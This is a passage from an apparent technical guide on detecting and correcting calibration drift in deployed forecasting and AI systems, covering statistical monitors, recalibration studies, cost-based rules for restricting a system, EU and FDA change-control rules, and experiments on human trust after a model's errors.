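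However, those losses make the simple product very slow to detect a late change. After 1,000 calibrated outcomes, the logarithm of the wealth has fallen to about −44, and it takes almost 1,000 more outcomes at the lower frequency to raise it to 3. One remedy is to divide the initial £1 among many gamblers who start betting at different times, so that some start near the change, without earlier losses.

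The guarantee fails when forecasts overlap. Suppose a system makes a 30-day forecast each day, and one surprise makes 30 consecutive forecasts at 80% fail together. That single event multiplies the wealth by 1.667³⁰, or about 4.5 million. If the event had a 20% chance of happening, so did the false alarm. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* confirms that the simple product is invalid when forecasts look more than one period ahead, and describes two corrections, one to the stopping rule and one to the e-values.

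A cruder correction is to split the forecasts into 30 streams, each with only one forecast open at a time, and to raise an alarm when any one stream reaches £600, rather than £20. This keeps the combined chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but each stream receives only one outcome a month.

### PITMonitor

The bets above require a calibrated starting point and a chosen alternative. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, presents PITMonitor, an anytime-valid monitor that requires neither:

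1. Convert each outcome to its percentile in the forecast distribution, which statisticians call the probability integral transform (PIT). If a model predicts a temperature and gives a 30% chance that it will be at or below the value that occurs, the PIT is 0.30. As long as the relation between forecasts and outcomes stays the same, the PITs keep the same distribution.
2. Rank the latest PIT among all those so far and turn the rank into a number between 0 and 1. The third lowest of 100 gives a random number between 0.02 and 0.03. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely.
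3. Bet on where that number will fall. PITMonitor divides the range into 100 bins and stakes more on bins that have received more numbers in the past. A bin with one and a half times its fair share pays 1.5, and one with half its fair share pays 0.5.
4. Multiply the payoffs. Since the date of any change is unknown, PITMonitor starts a new series of bets at every outcome, giving the series that begins at outcome $\tau$ an initial weight of $1/(\tau(\tau+1))$. These weights add up to 1.
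5. Raise an alarm when the weighted total reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for a 5% limit.

Each step updates the total to $M_t = e_t\,(M_{t-1} + w_t)$, where $e_t$ is the latest payoff and $w_t$ is the weight of the series that begins at that step. After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change occurred by finding the point after which the ranks look least evenly spread.

Farran tested PITMonitor on FriedmanDrift, a synthetic stream of numerical outcomes, using a neural network that was well calibrated at the start. Each of 10,000 test streams contained 2,500 samples before the change and 2,500 after it. The change was abrupt in one scenario, had a 500-sample transition in another, and spread in three steps to more of the input space in the third.

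| Monitor | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, abrupt | Delay, gradual | Delay, spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |

Both monitors detected the change in every stream where they hadn't already raised a false alarm. ADWIN was better on every measure in the table. PITMonitor dated the change well in the first two scenarios, with average errors of 1.2 and 6.8 samples, but was off by 1,839 samples in the third.

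The main reason to choose PITMonitor is therefore its guarantee on false alarms. ADWIN's 0.9% false alarm rate applies to 2,500 stable samples, and its formal limit covers one window, not an endless stream. If false alarms continued at the same rate, about 30% of streams would have one within 100,000 samples, while PITMonitor's limit would still be 5%. That difference could matter to a company with millions of outcomes or hundreds of systems. But a system with 200 outcomes a month would take over 40 years to produce 100,000 samples, so an overseer of one such system might reasonably prefer ADWIN's shorter delays.

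The benchmark is too narrow to settle the choice. It contains no yes-or-no events, for which PITMonitor would have to add random numbers. For example, an event with an 80% forecast would get a random PIT between 0.2 and 1 if it happened and between 0 and 0.2 if it didn't. This extra noise would weaken the signal. The "gradual" change also began abruptly, with half of the samples coming from the new conditions as soon as the transition started. Farran ran ADWIN and the other rival detectors at their default settings, which partly explains some very poor results. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of the CUSUM, raised a false alarm in 99.6% of streams.

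PITMonitor also differs from the calibration CUSUM in that it tests whether calibration has changed, not whether it is good. If a system's 80% forecasts have come true 65% of the time since launch, PITMonitor should not raise an alarm. If the provider then fixes the problem, the improvement may trigger one. The overseer can tell improvement from decline by comparing the PITs before and after the estimated date of the change, but needs a separate check for miscalibration at launch.

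PITMonitor detects changes more slowly after a long stable history because it bases its bets on all past ranks. Suppose those ranks are evenly spread, and after a change every new one falls in the lowest fifth. If the change comes after 2,500 outcomes, then 100 outcomes later each bet multiplies the evidence by about 1.15. If it comes after 25,000, the factor is only 1.02. Series that begin near a late change also have tiny initial weights. As new PITs join the pool used for ranking, later ones look less and less unusual, so PITMonitor may miss the change altogether if it doesn't raise an alarm before the signal fades. Farran suggests using fewer bins or periodically resetting the record of past ranks.

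The guarantee assumes that the PITs are independent and keep the same distribution until the change. Seasonal variation violates that assumption and could cause more false alarms than the 5% limit allows.

### Ignoring changes in the base rate

An overseer may want an alarm only for certain kinds of drift. For example, loan defaults rise in a recession, and a lender may already correct the overall level of its forecasts. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents an anytime-valid monitor for the calibration slope. Changes in the overall level of defaults don't affect the monitor, because it takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests only which loans defaulted.

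Suppose one loan has a 20% predicted risk and another 5%, and exactly one of them defaults. If the forecasts are right, it is the riskier loan with probability

$$\frac{1/4}{1/4 + 1/19} \approx 83\%.$$

If a recession doubles the odds of default for both loans, the factor of two cancels and the answer is still 83%. If the calibration slope falls to ½, the square roots of the odds replace the odds and the answer becomes 69%. The monitor therefore gains evidence when supposedly safe loans make up too many of the defaults, but it can't detect that there are too many defaults overall.

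### Choosing a monitor

| Method | Assumes | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily test at the 5% level | A single test on a fixed sample | Large errors within one batch | Small errors that build up over many batches |
| Calibration CUSUM | A calibrated start, independent outcomes and a chosen alternative | The chosen error and similar ones, quickly | Opposite errors, and errors much smaller than the alternative |
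| ADWIN on raw errors | Independent values within a known range | A shift in the average error | Miscalibration that leaves the average error unchanged |
| Davis and colleagues' curve with ADWIN | Enough outcomes to keep the curve up to date | Growing miscalibration | Miscalibration that is stable from the start |
| PITMonitor | Independent outcomes and stable conditions before the change | Most lasting changes, including improvements | Stable miscalibration, brief changes and some late ones |
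| Slope monitor in *Which Loans, Not How Many* | Forecasts in monthly groups | Forecasts that become too extreme or too timid | Changes in the overall level |

When outcomes are scarce, the CUSUM is usually the best choice, because the overseer's guess about the likely error makes up for some of the missing data. With 20 forecasts of 80% each month and a limit of 4, it detects a fall in the actual frequency to 66.7% in about three and a half months and gives a false alarm about every six years. The simplest form of ADWIN, with a year of earlier outcomes for comparison, would need a drop of about 31 percentage points to react in the same time. PITMonitor would have little evidence of a change by then, because with 100 bins its payoffs stay close to 1 for roughly the first 100 outcomes.

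The CUSUM also detects sudden breaks quickly if the overseer has chosen the right kind of error. If the overseer has no idea what to expect but outcomes are plentiful, ADWIN is a reasonable alternative, preferably with a calibration curve as its input. Betting methods can easily cover several possibilities at once because, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* points out, the average of several e-values is also a valid e-value. An overseer can split the initial £1 equally among four alternatives and keep the threshold of £20. If only one bet pays off, its 25p has to grow 80-fold to reach the threshold, which takes about 28 more outcomes in the example with halved odds.

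Slow drift is harder to catch. Suppose a system makes 200 forecasts at 80% a month, and the frequency of the predicted events falls by one point every 100 outcomes. Successive months then differ by only two points, half the standard error of the comparison. A CUSUM for halved odds doesn't tend to rise until the frequency reaches 73.7%, after about 630 outcomes. A CUSUM for a fall to 75% starts to rise after about 240 outcomes, but it climbs only about two thirds as fast as the first after a sudden fall to 66.7%. Running both helps detect both slow drift and sudden falls. Davis and colleagues' system also suits slow drift if there are enough outcomes, because its window can grow until the difference between old and new data becomes clear.

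The alarm limit should depend on what happens after an alarm. With 200 forecasts a month, each at 80%, a limit of 4 on the halved-odds chart gives a false alarm about every seven or eight months, which is acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to inspect the log. If an alarm takes the system out of service, a limit of 6 is better. It reduces false alarms to about one every five years, though detecting a real halving of the odds takes about six days longer.

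## What to do when calibration has changed

An alarm means that recent outcomes no longer fit the stated probabilities, but the right response depends on the cause. For example, if someone has recorded the outcomes wrongly, correcting the probabilities would make them worse. Overseers can save work by checking the outcome records first, then changes to the system, then whether the fault affects every kind of case, and finally whether the calibration intercept or slope has moved.

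### Finding the cause

Suppose a delivery system's 80% forecasts are now recorded as coming true only 74% of the time, because the warehouse has started logging orders when staff shelve them instead of when the lorry arrives. As a result, 8% of the punctual orders are recorded as late. Out of 200 forecasts, 53 now count as failures, but 13 of those orders arrived on time. If the overseer rechecks 20 randomly chosen failures, they can expect to find about five recording errors, and the chance of finding none is below 1%.

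An overseer can find the problem quickly by rechecking failures, but should also recheck successes when repairing the record, because correcting failures alone can only make the system look better. The overseer should also check whether the apparent change is due to late outcomes or to forecasts that led people to prevent the event.

If the records are sound, the overseer can look for a new version, prompt or setting around the estimated date of the change. The log holds a copy of each forecast's inputs, so the overseer can also rerun 200 old cases on the current system. If the average forecast for those cases has risen from 80% to 86%, the system has changed, even if the provider announced nothing. If the average is the same, the cause more likely lies in the cases, the outside world or the live data. Davis and colleagues note in their framework for maintaining clinical models that a technical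 fault can make a model seem to have declined when it is still accurate. A rerun on stored inputs can't reveal a broken data feed, so the overseer has to compare recent inputs with their original source.

If a fault such as a broken data feed caused the change, engineers should repair it before anyone recalibrates. Suppose the fault makes 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time. If the overseer corrects those forecasts to 70%, the corrected forecasts will be ten points too low once the feed works again.

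Overseers have to estimate the size and direction of any remaining error from outcomes, because the base rate can be misleading. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) studied a score for identifying US school students who had attempted suicide in the past year. They fitted it to a 2015 national survey, using 14 questions on topics such as bullying and sleep, and applied it unchanged to the 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 surveys.

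Between 2015 and 2023, the share of students reporting an attempt rose from 8.6% to 9.5%. Even though the share rose, the old score was too high, with about 90 reported attempts for every 100 it predicted. Changes in the students' answers would have raised the average risk by 1.9 percentage points, but students with the same answers had become less likely to report an attempt, which lowered it by 1.0 point. Only the intercept had moved. The score's AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 in all four later surveys, and its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1.

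### Drift in one group

Suppose the delivery system makes 1,000 forecasts at 80%. The 800 about domestic suppliers come true 80% of the time and the 200 about overseas suppliers 65% of the time, so 77% come true overall. An overseer who corrects every forecast to 77% makes the domestic forecasts three points too low and leaves the overseas ones 12 points too high.

Separate corrections would be better here, but small groups give noisy estimates. One compromise is to move each group's estimate part of the way from the overall figure toward the group's observed frequency. If true frequencies typically differ between groups by 5 points, the earlier formula for carrying evidence across versions gives the overseas group's 200 outcomes about three quarters of the weight, for an estimate of 68%. If the same 65% came from only 20 outcomes, it would get a quarter of the weight, and the estimate would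 be 74%. The overseer should choose the groups beforehand, as with any such test.

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied drift by sex and race in 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They also used an automatic system to monitor versions of the models and recalibrate them for the whole population, as is common practice. The system updated the mortality model twice in ten years, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

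The original pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men but stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between the sexes. The updates then improved calibration more for men than for women, so the gap did not narrow. Men had about ten times as many operations as women, which probably explains why a correction for the whole population helped them more. An overseer should therefore check the error in each group as well as the gap between them.

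The results also depended on the measure. The original pneumonia model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed, but its accuracy gap widened. Calibration gaps between Black and White patients were mostly stable, though they rose in 2023 for two of the models. However, the pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients, and the updates improved accuracy for both groups without closing that gap. The researchers call their study exploratory. They tested many measures without fully correcting for multiple comparisons, and had too few patients from other racial groups to study them.

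Checking calibration within a group requires knowing who belongs to it. Ma and colleagues left sex, race and sexual identity out of their score, so they could not check its calibration within those groups. They recommend that users of such a score test it by group even if group membership is not an input.

### Corrections from smallest to largest

The smallest correction changes only the intercept. It adds the same number $a$ to the log-odds of every forecast:

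$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \text{logit}(p) + a .$$

The overseer chooses $a$ so that the corrected forecasts add up to the number of events that happened. In the opening June example, the 80% and 20% forecasts added up to 100 events but only 80 happened, so $a$ is −0.62, the calibration intercept.

An 80% forecast has log-odds of ln 4 = 1.39. Adding −0.62 gives 0.77, which converts back to

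$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{e^{0.77}}{1+e^{0.77}} \approx 68\% .$$

In the same way, 20% becomes 12%. Subtracting ten percentage points from every forecast would also have given the right total, but it would turn a 5% forecast into −5%, whereas the log-odds adjustment turns it into 2.8%.

The actual frequencies in June were 70% and 10%, so the corrected forecasts are still about two points off. Correcting the slope as well would match both figures exactly, but two adjustable numbers can always match two groups. The slope's 95% interval runs from about 0.82 to 1.38, so there is no good evidence that it has moved. The intercept is also uncertain. Its interval of −0.97 to −0.27 means the right figure for an 80% forecast could be anywhere from 60% to 75%.

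| Correction | What it changes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | Moves all log-odds up or down by the same amount | Forecasts and outcomes, usually at least a few hundred |
| Intercept and slope | Also makes forecasts more or less extreme | The same, with forecasts spread over a range of probabilities |
| Flexible curve | Adjusts each part of the scale separately | About 2,500 outcomes to estimate ten levels to within five points each |
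| Refitting | Re-estimates the weights inside the model | The model's inputs as well, and many events for each weight |
| Replacement | Changes the model, its inputs or both | New training data, separate test data and a silent trial |

The first three corrections need only forecasts and outcomes, so an overseer can apply them to a language model that only the provider can retrain. But they can't improve discrimination, so if that has fallen too, the overseer has to consider refitting or replacing the model.

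The overseer should test any correction on later outcomes before using it, because a correction fitted to a short recent window can increase the error, as Liu found for click predictions. The log should keep both the original and corrected probabilities. Otherwise the overseer may fit the next correction to a mix of forecasts from before and after this one.

Recalibration also changes how many cases cross a fixed threshold. A company that acts on every forecast above 70% would have acted on all of June's 80% forecasts before the correction but on none afterwards. A similar effect may have occurred in Davis and colleagues' surgical study. Updating the readmission model improved its calibration and accuracy, but the share of readmissions it caught fell below its original level, probably because the corrected risks were lower while the cut-off stayed the same.

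### Evidence on simple and complex updates

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* tested three of these corrections on a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The researchers fitted the model to US patients from 2007 to 2009, when the one-year death rate was 17.8%, and updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015, when the rate was 13.2%. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. The paper reports how each method performed on the next quarter's patients when it updated the model with the latest one, two, four or eight quarters of data.

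| Data used | Intercept: Brier score, slope | Intercept and slope: Brier score, slope | Refitting: Brier score, slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.113, 0.76 | 0.113, 0.77 | 0.118, 0.02 |
| 2 quarters | 0.113, 0.77 | 0.113, 0.85 | 0.115, 0.36 |
| 4 quarters | 0.113, 0.80 | 0.113, 0.91 | 0.114, 0.53 |
| 8 quarters | 0.113, 0.80 | 0.113, 0.92 | 0.113, 0.76 |

Without any updates, the Brier score was 0.118 and the slope 0.79. The two simple corrections therefore helped at every window length, while refitting on a single quarter scored no better than not updating and made the forecasts far too extreme. Refitting meant estimating 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. One of the model's predictors was a large rise in creatinine (a marker of kidney function), but in seven of the 24 quarters no patient had one, so the data from those quarters contained no information about that predictor's weight.

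The researchers also tried a procedure that uses statistical tests to choose among no update, the two simple corrections and refitting. This did not protect against having too little data. With one quarter of data, the procedure chose refitting five times, and its overall slope was only 0.12.

In a more controlled comparison, Ma and colleagues drew between 250 and 4,000 records from each later survey, used them to update the 2015 score, and tested the result on students from different sampling areas. They repeated this 50 times for each survey and sample size. With 250 records, which contained a median of 19 to 27 attempts, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04. Correcting the intercept gave a better Brier score and AUC than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey.

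A score counted as closely calibrated if its intercept was within 0.10 of 0 and its slope between 0.90 and 1.10. With 1,000 records, correcting the intercept alone met this standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions, depending on the survey. Correcting both the intercept and the slope met it in 66% to 84%, and refitting met it in 22% to 70%. With 2,000 records, correcting the intercept alone met it in 92% to 100%. These numbers would not apply everywhere, partly because the survey's design meant that 1,000 records held only as much information as about 380 to 640 independent ones.

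More complex updates did better for the Covid-19 models in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*. The researchers updated a model whenever its average distance from the calibration curve exceeded three percentage points in a moving window of 2,000 patients. For their main model, this error was 11.9 points without updates. Correcting the intercept reduced it to 2.1 points, correcting both the intercept and the slope reduced it to 1.6, and refitting the model with the same six predictors reduced it to 1.4. Correcting the intercept alone therefore achieved 93% of the improvement from refitting.

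The number of events per predictor may explain much of the difference between the studies.

| Study and data per update | Events per predictor | Refitting compared with an intercept correction |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescents, 250 records | 1–2 | Worse in every repetition |
| Lung transplants, 1 quarter | 4 | Much worse |
| Adolescents, 1,000 records | 6–8 | Worse in almost every repetition |
| Lung transplants, 8 quarters | 32 | About equal |
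| Covid-19, 2,000 patients | 36 | Slightly better calibrated |

The lung-transplant figures are counts of the parameters that refitting re-estimates. The Covid-19 figure uses the average death rate over the whole test period. The table can't establish a minimum, because the models and populations differ in other ways too.

The lung-transplant results are also somewhat optimistic. The study updated the model with each quarter's one-year outcomes and tested it on the next quarter's patients, but doctors would have treated those patients before the outcomes were known. The Covid-19 researchers waited 28 days for outcomes before each update, and found that skipping this wait made their results look too good. But they chose the window length and error limit partly using data that they later included in their overall results.

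A newer model is not always better calibrated. Ma and colleagues compared the 2015 score with scores fitted to the survey just before each test year. The newer score's intercept was better in 2019 (0.04 against −0.12) and worse in 2021 (0.13 against 0.03), and the two were about equal in 2023.

Updating a score that is still well calibrated can also make it worse. In 2021 the old score met the researchers' standard without correction, but after an intercept correction based on 1,000 records, it missed that standard in 16% of repetitions. The study compares students' answers with attempts they reported in the same survey, so it does not test forecasts of future events. Only 35% of the 2023 sample took part, which may also have affected the comparison over time.

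### Setting a tolerance from costs

An error matters if it leads to worse decisions. Suppose a retailer lets a language model approve refund requests, and the model estimates the probability that each request is valid. A typical invalid refund costs £200. A human check costs £12 and catches 80% of invalid requests. If a share $f$ of the requests is invalid, a check saves 0.8 × $f$ × £200 = £160$f$ on average, which exceeds its £12 cost when $f$ is above 7.5%.

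If the model is calibrated, 5% of the requests it rates at 95% are invalid. The retailer can therefore tolerate an error of 2.5 percentage points before it should check them all. In general, the tolerance is

$$\frac{R}{cL} - (1-p),$$

where $R$ is the cost of a check, $L$ is the loss from an error, $c$ is the share of errors that a check catches and $p$ is the stated probability. At 98% the tolerance is 5.5 points. At 90% it is negative, so the retailer should check those requests even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

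Overseers can use the same method to decide when to suspend the model. Suppose processing a request entirely by hand costs £25 and catches 95% of invalid requests. The average cost is then £25 + £10$f$, compared with £12 + £40$f$ for checking the model's approvals. Manual processing is cheaper if more than 43% of requests are invalid.

Some uses of a score tolerate much larger errors than others. Ma and colleagues calculate that an intercept error of 0.10 would turn a 20% risk into 18.4% or 21.6%. If a school refers every student above 20% for help, that error could change which students it refers. It would make no difference if the school has room for a fixed number of students and refers those with the highest scores. They advise basing the acceptable error on the intended action rather than on their study's standard.

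Clinical researchers assess such harms with a measure called *net benefit*. If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 20%, they implicitly accept up to four unnecessary treatments for each patient who needs one. Suppose a model that overestimates risk puts 30 of 100 patients above the threshold, and only five of them need treatment. The net benefit is 5 − 25/4 = −1.25 per 100 patients, which is worse than treating nobody. In the Covid-19 study, the models without updates had a negative net benefit over a wide range of thresholds, while the updated models had a mostly positive one.

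### Restricting and restoring use

Overseers should fix the rules for restricting a system before they see its results. Otherwise people who like the system can always find a reason to wait, and its critics can find a reason to act. Suppose the retailer audits 20 randomly chosen requests a month from those the model rated at 95%. It thinks there is a 2% chance in any month that the model has broken down, in which case 20% of those requests would be invalid instead of 5%. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities:

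| Invalid requests among 20 | Probability of a breakdown | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Below 2% | Continue |
| 3 | 7% | Widen the stated uncertainty and audit more requests |
| 4–8 | 25% or more | Check every request |
| 9 or more | Over 99% | Suspend the model |

With three invalid requests, the retailer could show staff a range of 80–95% instead of 95%. Averaging the two possibilities gives an invalid share of 6%, so a check is now worth its cost on refunds above about £250, down from £300.

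Four invalid requests justify checking every request, even though the model is probably still working. Checking 1,000 requests saves £20,000 if the model has broken down and loses £4,000 if it hasn't, so checking is worthwhile if the probability of a breakdown is above 4/(4 + 20), or about 17%. A calibrated model would produce four or more invalid requests in about one month out of 63. Breakdowns are so rare that about 57% of the restrictions under this rule would be needless, but the savings from the others would more than cover their cost.

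With nine invalid requests, the estimated share is 45%, just above the 43% limit for manual processing. Suspending a system also makes sense if nobody can tell how wrong it has become. Davis, Dorn and colleagues cite a hospital that temporarily switched off its sepsis model after the model's alerts rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic.

Restoring a system should take stronger evidence than restricting it. If the retailer lifted the restriction as soon as the probability fell below 17%, three valid requests in a row would be enough to lift it, even after an audit that found four invalid ones. The next invalid request would bring the restriction back. Switching back and forth confuses staff, and a fault that nobody has explained may return.

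The retailer could instead wait until the probability has fallen back to 2%. That takes at least 17 valid requests in a row, or about 30 audits on average if the model is working. Meanwhile, the model can keep making forecasts for auditors to score, while staff checks limit the damage. The calculation leaves out the effect on users' trust. Davis and colleagues warn, in their framework for model maintenance, that regaining trust after a visible failure takes systematic effort.

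Under these cautious rules, a needless restriction can be expensive. At 20 audits a month, 30 audits take six weeks. If the model rates 1,000 requests a month at 95%, the restriction costs about £6,000 over that time. The retailer could reduce this cost by auditing all 30 requests at once. If engineers find and repair a definite fault, rerunning the affected cases may justify lifting the restriction sooner. The restriction should also have a review date, because otherwise a false alarm could keep a useful system out of service indefinitely.

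### Monitoring and change-control rules

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. They must do this under a written plan and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The article does not set a tolerance for calibration error.

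The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act's timetable because standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

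The start date of the monitoring duty itself is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists it as applicable since 2 August 2026 for some of those products, so their providers may not have until 2028. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

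National authorities must also order an operator to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system that presents a risk and breaks the rules, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The operator has at most 15 working days to comply, or less if another product law sets a shorter limit. The amended Act also allows providers and deployers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help an overseer check whether calibration has drifted in one group.

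The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree on changes in advance through an optional *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. A manufacturer could use a plan to specify when it will correct a model's intercept, which outcomes it will use and what test the corrected model must pass. A change outside the plan may need a new application, so a manufacturer that expects drift has good reason to include recalibration from the start.

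## How people misjudge a record of errors

Even with a good log and rules agreed in advance, someone has to decide whether a run of errors means that a system has changed. Experiments with games of chance and with AI advisers show that people both see changes that haven't happened and miss real ones.

### Rare changes and noisy evidence

Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had people at the University of Chicago watch a computer draw coloured balls from an urn of mostly red balls. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. The chance of a switch ranged from 2% to 20% per draw, and the mix in the urns from 60:40 to 90:10. Participants could see both numbers on the screen throughout.

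In the first experiment, 40 participants stated the probability of a switch after every ball. When switches were common and the urns very different, a blue ball should have raised that probability by 23.1 percentage points, but participants raised it by only 11.6. When switches were rare and the urns similar, they raised it by 2.2 points instead of 5.6. The shortfall was larger in points in the first case but smaller as a share of the correct response, so the other two experiments give clearer evidence.

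In Massey and Wu's second experiment, 32 students judged sequences chosen so that the correct probability of a switch between urns was about the same in every setting. The students tended to overestimate this probability when switches were rare and the urns similar, and to underestimate it when switches were common and the urns different. In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They should have started to predict blue once a switch was more likely than not. On average, they started when the chance of a switch was 11% if switches were rare and the urns similar, and 90% if switches were common and the urns very different.

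Massey and Wu use the term *system neglect* for people's tendency to react mainly to the run of signals and pay too little attention to how often changes happen and how much each signal reveals. People also make a related mistake about sample size. If a coin lands on one side 70% of the time and nobody knows which, the odds that it favours heads are about 13 to 1 after four heads in five tosses and about 30 to 1 after 32 heads in 60, yet the first result seems more convincing.

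Overseers can face either situation. A failed 80% forecast is 1.67 times as likely when the true frequency has fallen to two thirds as when it is still 80%, so it is about as informative as a blue ball from the most similar urns, where the ratio is 1.5. If the system rarely changes, an overseer is likely to overreact to a few such failures. A failed 99% forecast is ten times as likely when the true frequency has fallen to 90% as when it is still 99%. An overseer who sees one just after a provider has replaced the model is more likely to underreact.

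How strongly people react also seems to depend on the form of the question. Participants who stated probabilities underreacted in 11 of the 12 settings of the first experiment, while those who made predictions changed their minds 42% more often than they should have. Massey and Wu suggest that people adjust a number too little, but have to make a large change when they switch between two options. Deciding whether to keep or suspend a system is closer to the prediction task.

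### Trust in algorithms before and after errors

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people react to seeing a statistical model make mistakes. In five studies, each with between 206 and 1,036 participants, people forecast either how well business students would do or how US states would rank by airline passengers. Some first saw the results of 10 or 15 forecasts by the model, a human (usually themselves) or both. All participants then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's forecasts or the human's.

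The model outperformed human forecasters in every study. Their error was 15–29% higher than the model's in the student studies and 90–97% higher in the airline studies. Of the participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model win, but they were still less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen its results. The published test statistics for this effect correspond to correlations of 0.38 and 0.23 in two of the student studies. In the airline studies, where the model's lead was larger, the correlations were only 0.12 and, in the team's own larger replication, 0.15. In the smaller airline study, the effect was not significant among those who had seen the model win.

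It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model. In the first study, it came within five percentile places of a student's true rank less than one time in five, and people who hadn't seen this may have expected better. Their confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only its results. The mistake was switching to human forecasts, which had larger errors. Confidence in the human forecasts fell significantly in only one of the four studies that tested this.

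These models gave single numbers without probabilities, and the results don't show that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Work on language models also suggests that initial trust is high. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, report four preregistered experiments in which advisers tried to persuade people of an answer to a reasoning question. In the experiment that compared language models with human advisers, the models succeeded 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

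Their first experiment followed 123 students through five conversations with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. In the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, and students found out the right answer after each one. The table shows how often they adopted the model's answer when it disagreed with theirs.

| Model's record | First conversation | Fourth | Fifth |
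|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The rise in the fifth conversation probably reflects the choice of question. Students had little confidence in their own answer to it (21% on average, compared with 91% for the first four), and they would have switched about 40% of the time by chance. Still, switching 61% of the time is high for an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. The students had noticed the errors, since they rated this model as wrong far more often than the others, but they relied on it anyway when they were unsure themselves.

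### When one error justifies a strong reaction

A strong reaction to a single error can be rational if the error reveals a new kind of failure. But suppose a delivery system gives an order a 95% chance of arriving on time, and it arrives late. A calibrated system would miss 5% of such forecasts, and one that has broken down might miss 10%. The miss doubles the odds of a breakdown, which would raise its probability from 1% to about 2%.

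Now suppose the system had also been given a letter from the supplier announcing its closure. If a working system makes a mistake like that once in 10,000 forecasts and a broken one once in 50, the same miss multiplies the odds of a breakdown by 200, which raises the probability from 1% to 67%.

This argument's weak point is that almost any failure looks unique to someone who has read the details, so the overseer should search the log for similar cases. If the system has ignored such letters since launch, the failure is serious but not new, and the measured calibration already reflects it. If the system handled the last 300 correctly, something has probably changed.

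An experiment on confident mistakes shows how hard it can be to tell whether a reaction is excessive. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people recruited online bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered each of 60 questions correctly. They saw the AI's confidence before betting and the result afterwards. For some participants, the AI gave a run of wrong answers with 70–100% confidence, starting at the eleventh question.

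| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 2.9¢ |

A single confident error had no significant effect on bets, but three or more significantly reduced them, and bets barely recovered over the remaining questions. Five correct answers given with low confidence reduced bets less than five confident errors did.

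Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the AI's answers outside the run of errors as calibrated, but they were only loosely so, because every answer with more than 55% confidence was right. The run was therefore a new kind of failure, and participants had good reason to react. Over a whole game with five errors in the run, about 14 of 19 answers with at least 70% confidence would have been right. Counting them all equally gives a success rate of about 74%, so some lasting caution made sense. The lack of recovery between the earlier and later questions is harder to justify, because the evidence kept improving.

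Distrust also spread from one type of question to the other. When confident errors appeared only in the mathematics questions or only in the trivia questions, average bets fell significantly on both types, to 5.0 cents on the affected type and 5.4 cents on the other. This is sensible if the same fault might affect both types.

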